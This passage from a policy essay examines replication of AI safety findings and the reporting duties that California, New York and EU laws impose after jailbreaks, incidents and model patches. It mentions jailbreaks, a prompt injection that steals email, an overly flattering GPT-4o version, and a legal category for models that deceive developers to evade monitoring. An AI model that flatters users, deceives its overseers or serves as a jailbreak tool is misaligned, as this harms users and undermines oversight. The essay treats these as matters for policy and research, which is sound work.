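Researchers should also save the models' answers. Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore HELM only because its maintainers had published them. With saved answers, someone can check the original grading years later, even if the model is no longer available. If an answer contains dangerous instructions, the researcher could publish its hash and give the text to a trusted body to hold.

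Researchers can easily limit a claim to the dates of their tests. "This version gave unsafe answers to 40% of our prompts between 3 and 7 March, through the API" stays correct after a patch, while "this model is unsafe" may not. However, a date does not help anyone repeat the test, and people who cite the paper may leave it out. Researchers could also rerun a small sample shortly before publication. If the failure rate has fallen, the system has probably improved, and the paper has results from before and after the change. Pozzobon and colleagues similarly recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a new model is added to a benchmark, and redoing the older results if those scores change.

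### Keeping old versions and their weaknesses

A second team cannot run the original system from any of these records. Michaelov and colleagues want providers to offer exact versions and keep them available long enough for most comparisons. Current terms guarantee much less. A comment on the LessWrong post quotes Anthropic's promise of at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, but many journals take longer than that to review a paper. The comment also mentions a commitment to preserve the weights of retired models, which doesn't help researchers who can't use them. The European Open Source AI Index describes calls to keep Claude Opus 3 available for replication and notes that this conflicts with developers' business interests.

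Much safety research would need more than a permanent snapshot of the weights. To repeat a June 2026 test of Fable 5, for example, a researcher would also need the classifier, system prompt and routing rules in use at the time.

The serious objection to keeping old versions available is that they keep their old weaknesses. If a paper describes a jailbreak and the public can still access the version on which it works, anyone who reads the paper could use the jailbreak despite the fix. Michaelov and colleagues do not weigh this risk in their main argument. It is greatest for open-weight models, because the developer cannot patch or withdraw the copies that make replication possible.

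The risk of giving researchers an old version depends on its weakness. Access to the overly flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 would endanger few people, since the harm came from ordinary users relying on it. A version that gives useful help with a biological weapon should not be available to every academic who asks. In such cases, the provider could keep the old system offline and let a body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute run the replication. The team replicating the study would submit its prompts and receive only grades for the model's answers. CAISI has already tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, so this arrangement is feasible, at least while the provider still has both versions.

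This would be slower than ordinary access, and other researchers would have to trust the body's grading. Providers would also have to pay to store and occasionally run systems that produce no revenue. They could limit the cost by keeping each replaced safeguard for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and longer when a published paper depends on it.

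## What the law requires after an AI incident or a change to a model

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to tell anyone about a repair, but four laws limit that choice. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act covers developers of powerful general-purpose models, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices.

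All four mainly require companies to tell governments about serious harm or attacks. None sets a number of days for repairing a model, whereas BOD 26-04 gives US federal agencies fixed deadlines for installing patches. The order that took Fable 5 offline relied on separate export-control powers.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and its code of practice | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
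| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A serious incident, such as a death | A flaw that attackers have exploited, or a severe security incident |
| First report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 24 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
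| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Not the report itself | Not the report itself, but the company must inform affected users |
| Deadline for the fix | None | None | None | No number of days; without delay from December 2027 |

### Harm comes first in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

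- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

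A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Learning of a jailbreak is therefore not enough to require a report, even if the jailbroken model will explain how to make a biological weapon. The condition about human oversight also excludes many cyberattacks, because a criminal who directs a jailbroken model step by step is overseeing it. Based on the public facts, neither Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 nor Grok's sexualised images would have met the definition.

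The law is less clear about attacks that do less damage than they might have. If someone uses a model's advice to make a weapon that could have killed hundreds but kills three, a developer could argue that the catastrophic risk never materialised. A regulator could reply that the deaths resulted from exactly that risk, and the wording supports either reading.

SB 53 excludes risks posed by information only if that information is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic's argument that other AI models could find the flaws in Amazon's report would therefore not be enough on its own to qualify for this exclusion.

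The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, uses the same definitions as California's law but sets a shorter deadline. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A developer that has strong evidence on day 1 and confirms the incident on day 10 must report it in New York by day 4, but may have until day 25 in California if "discovering" means confirming. Both states require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

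Members of the public can also report incidents to both states. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal for reporting critical safety incidents, but this does not settle where to report a jailbreak that has not yet harmed anyone.

Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials can share the reports with other parts of government, and from January 2027 California must publish anonymised summaries of them. These summaries could include the number of incidents the state reviewed, but readers could not use them to compare how long developers took to fix their models.

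California and New York require large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents. Both states can fine a developer for not following its framework. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York's rises to $3 million after the first. A developer can therefore make a repair deadline enforceable by including it in the framework. If Anthropic, for example, included target repair times, missing them could bring a fine, so developers have a reason to avoid precise promises.

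New York's new office can consider requiring further information after an incident, which might include the date and nature of the fix.

### A lower threshold under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's incident duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must track serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident can qualify as serious if the model directly or indirectly led to even one death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

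The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that gives developers one way to meet these duties. Under the code, a developer must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten and most other serious harm within fifteen. The developer then sends updates until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. The code sets no deadline for resolving the incident.

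EU law could therefore require a report where neither US state does. But it may be hard to prove that a model contributed to an incident. Someone who followed a chatbot's dangerous medical advice may already have been seriously ill, and the developer may not learn of the case until a relative or journalist contacts it.

### Hosted AI under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act has required companies to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers have exploited a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident.

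The final report is due within 14 days after the fix, so a slow repair postpones it. A company that takes 100 days to fix a flaw has until day 114 to file it.

The 24-hour reporting period begins once the company has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain that a flaw has been exploited, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The reporting platform does not yet record that moment for exploited flaws, so a company needs its own evidence of when it knew. A customer's complaint or a news report can start the 24-hour period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

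Whether the Act covers a hosted model depends on how people access it. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's guidance includes apps installed on a phone but generally excludes services used only through a web browser. The Act would therefore cover a chatbot's phone app but usually not its website.

When the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) covers an app, it can also cover the company's servers. It treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the processing, or had it designed, and the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. Its example is a mobile app that needs an interface run by the manufacturer. A chatbot app that sends every question to its maker's model fits that description well. OpenAI's Atlas browser and xAI's Grok Build also run on the user's computer and depend on hosted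 models.

The regulation excludes cloud services that the manufacturer isn't responsible for designing, so it would cover an app built on another company's model but probably not the hosted model itself. The model's provider may instead have security duties under NIS 2, an EU directive that covers cloud services.

These readings could change, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted its guidance on the Act on 27 July, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* describes the guidance as approved but awaiting formal adoption. The Commission may also issue guidance on how the Act overlaps with the AI Act.

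For jailbreaks, the definition of exploitation may matter more than the boundary between app and website. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a flaw counts as exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it in a system without the owner's permission. A company need not report a flaw that it patches before anyone exploits it. The Deep Research leak would probably not have been reportable, since Radware had seen no attacks, but it could easily have become so if OpenAI's records had shown an attack.

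A prompt injection that steals a user's email could fit this definition. Persuading a chatbot to give prohibited advice is much less certain to count as exploiting a vulnerability, because the user has permission to use the service, though not in that way.

### When a patch counts as a modification

California and New York both require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Neither law defines "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides whether a change qualifies.

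New weights are the change most likely to qualify, because both laws count later training towards the total computing used to train a model. A retrained model whose behavior changes as much as GPT-4o's did in April 2025 might qualify, unless the developer's framework covers only changes in dangerous abilities.

A new safety classifier or an edited system prompt probably would not qualify, since neither changes the main model's weights. A regulator could argue otherwise, because both laws define an AI model broadly as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the instructions and filters around the weights. But the regulator would also have to show that the change was substantial, and a few new sentences in a prompt are unlikely to meet that test unless they remove an important safeguard.

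Even a developer that substantially modifies a model would not have to list every change. The transparency report covers items such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can meet these requirements in a system card without identifying which reported jailbreak led to the new version.

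Under the EU code, signatories give the AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable, and must update it if they have reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds. Further training, a serious incident or a near miss can each require an update. A universal jailbreak might therefore require one even if the developer has changed nothing, if the original report relied on the safeguard that failed.

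Loosening a classifier is more likely to require an updated report than adding one that only strengthens an adequate safeguard. Before Anthropic allowed more biology questions in August 2026, for instance, it needed to know whether its earlier reasons for considering Fable 5 safe still applied. If a developer deliberately makes a change that undermines its reasons for considering a model safe, the code asks it to finish updating the report before releasing the change. The AI Office receives the updated report, but the public may see only a summary or nothing.

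Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a substantial modification makes the product a new one that needs another conformity assessment. Most security updates are not substantial modifications, because they reduce risk. Addleshaw Goddard lists exceptions, such as an update that greatly alters how data moves or adds a new way to reach the product from outside. A stricter classifier or a cautious prompt edit would rarely do either. Sending blocked requests to another company's model might count as an exception if the manufacturer had not considered that data flow in its risk assessment.

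### A jailbreak on Monday and a new classifier on Friday

Suppose a large developer learns of a serious jailbreak on Monday 1 February 2027, retrains a classifier by Friday 5 February and announces nothing. All four laws apply to the company, which has signed the EU code and offers its own phone app in Europe. Its duties depend mainly on how people had already used the jailbreak. The table assumes that the company also learned of that use on Monday.

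| | Only the researcher who found it had used it | Criminals used it to plan an attack that led to one death | Attackers used it to steal data from the app's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| RAISE Act | No report | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| AI Act and code | No incident report, but perhaps an updated model report | By 11 February if the model contributed to the death | By 6 February if it was a serious cybersecurity breach |
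| Cyber Resilience Act | No report | Untested | 2 February, 4 February and 19 February |

In the first case, the company can probably keep the repair secret from the public under all four laws. It may have to tell the AI Office if the jailbreak undermined the reasons in its model report. The company could argue that Friday's classifier restored those reasons, but that would depend on whether it also stopped variations of the technique.

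Both state laws still prohibit the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Saying nothing about the repair probably doesn't count as a false or misleading statement. But the company could be fined if it announced that nobody had found a way past its weapons safeguards while knowing of a jailbreak that had produced weapons instructions.

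In the second case, the criminals planned the attack themselves and only one person died, so the state definitions probably exclude it unless the damage exceeded $1 billion. The AI Act would require the company to investigate whether the model's help led to the death. The code would require a report by Wednesday if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The Cyber Resilience Act is harder to apply because the criminals used the jailbreak on the company's model but harmed someone else's system.

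The company has the least freedom to stay silent in the third case. The attackers exploited a flaw in a covered product, so the early warning is due on Tuesday and the full notification on Thursday, before the classifier is ready. The final report is due two weeks after Friday's fix. The law also requires the company to inform the affected users, even if it fixes the flaw on time.

After 11 December 2027, the Act will also require companies to publish information about flaws they have fixed with a security update. In justified cases, a company may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. That reason for delay would not apply to a hosted classifier once the updated version was running on all the company's servers, because users would have nothing to install.
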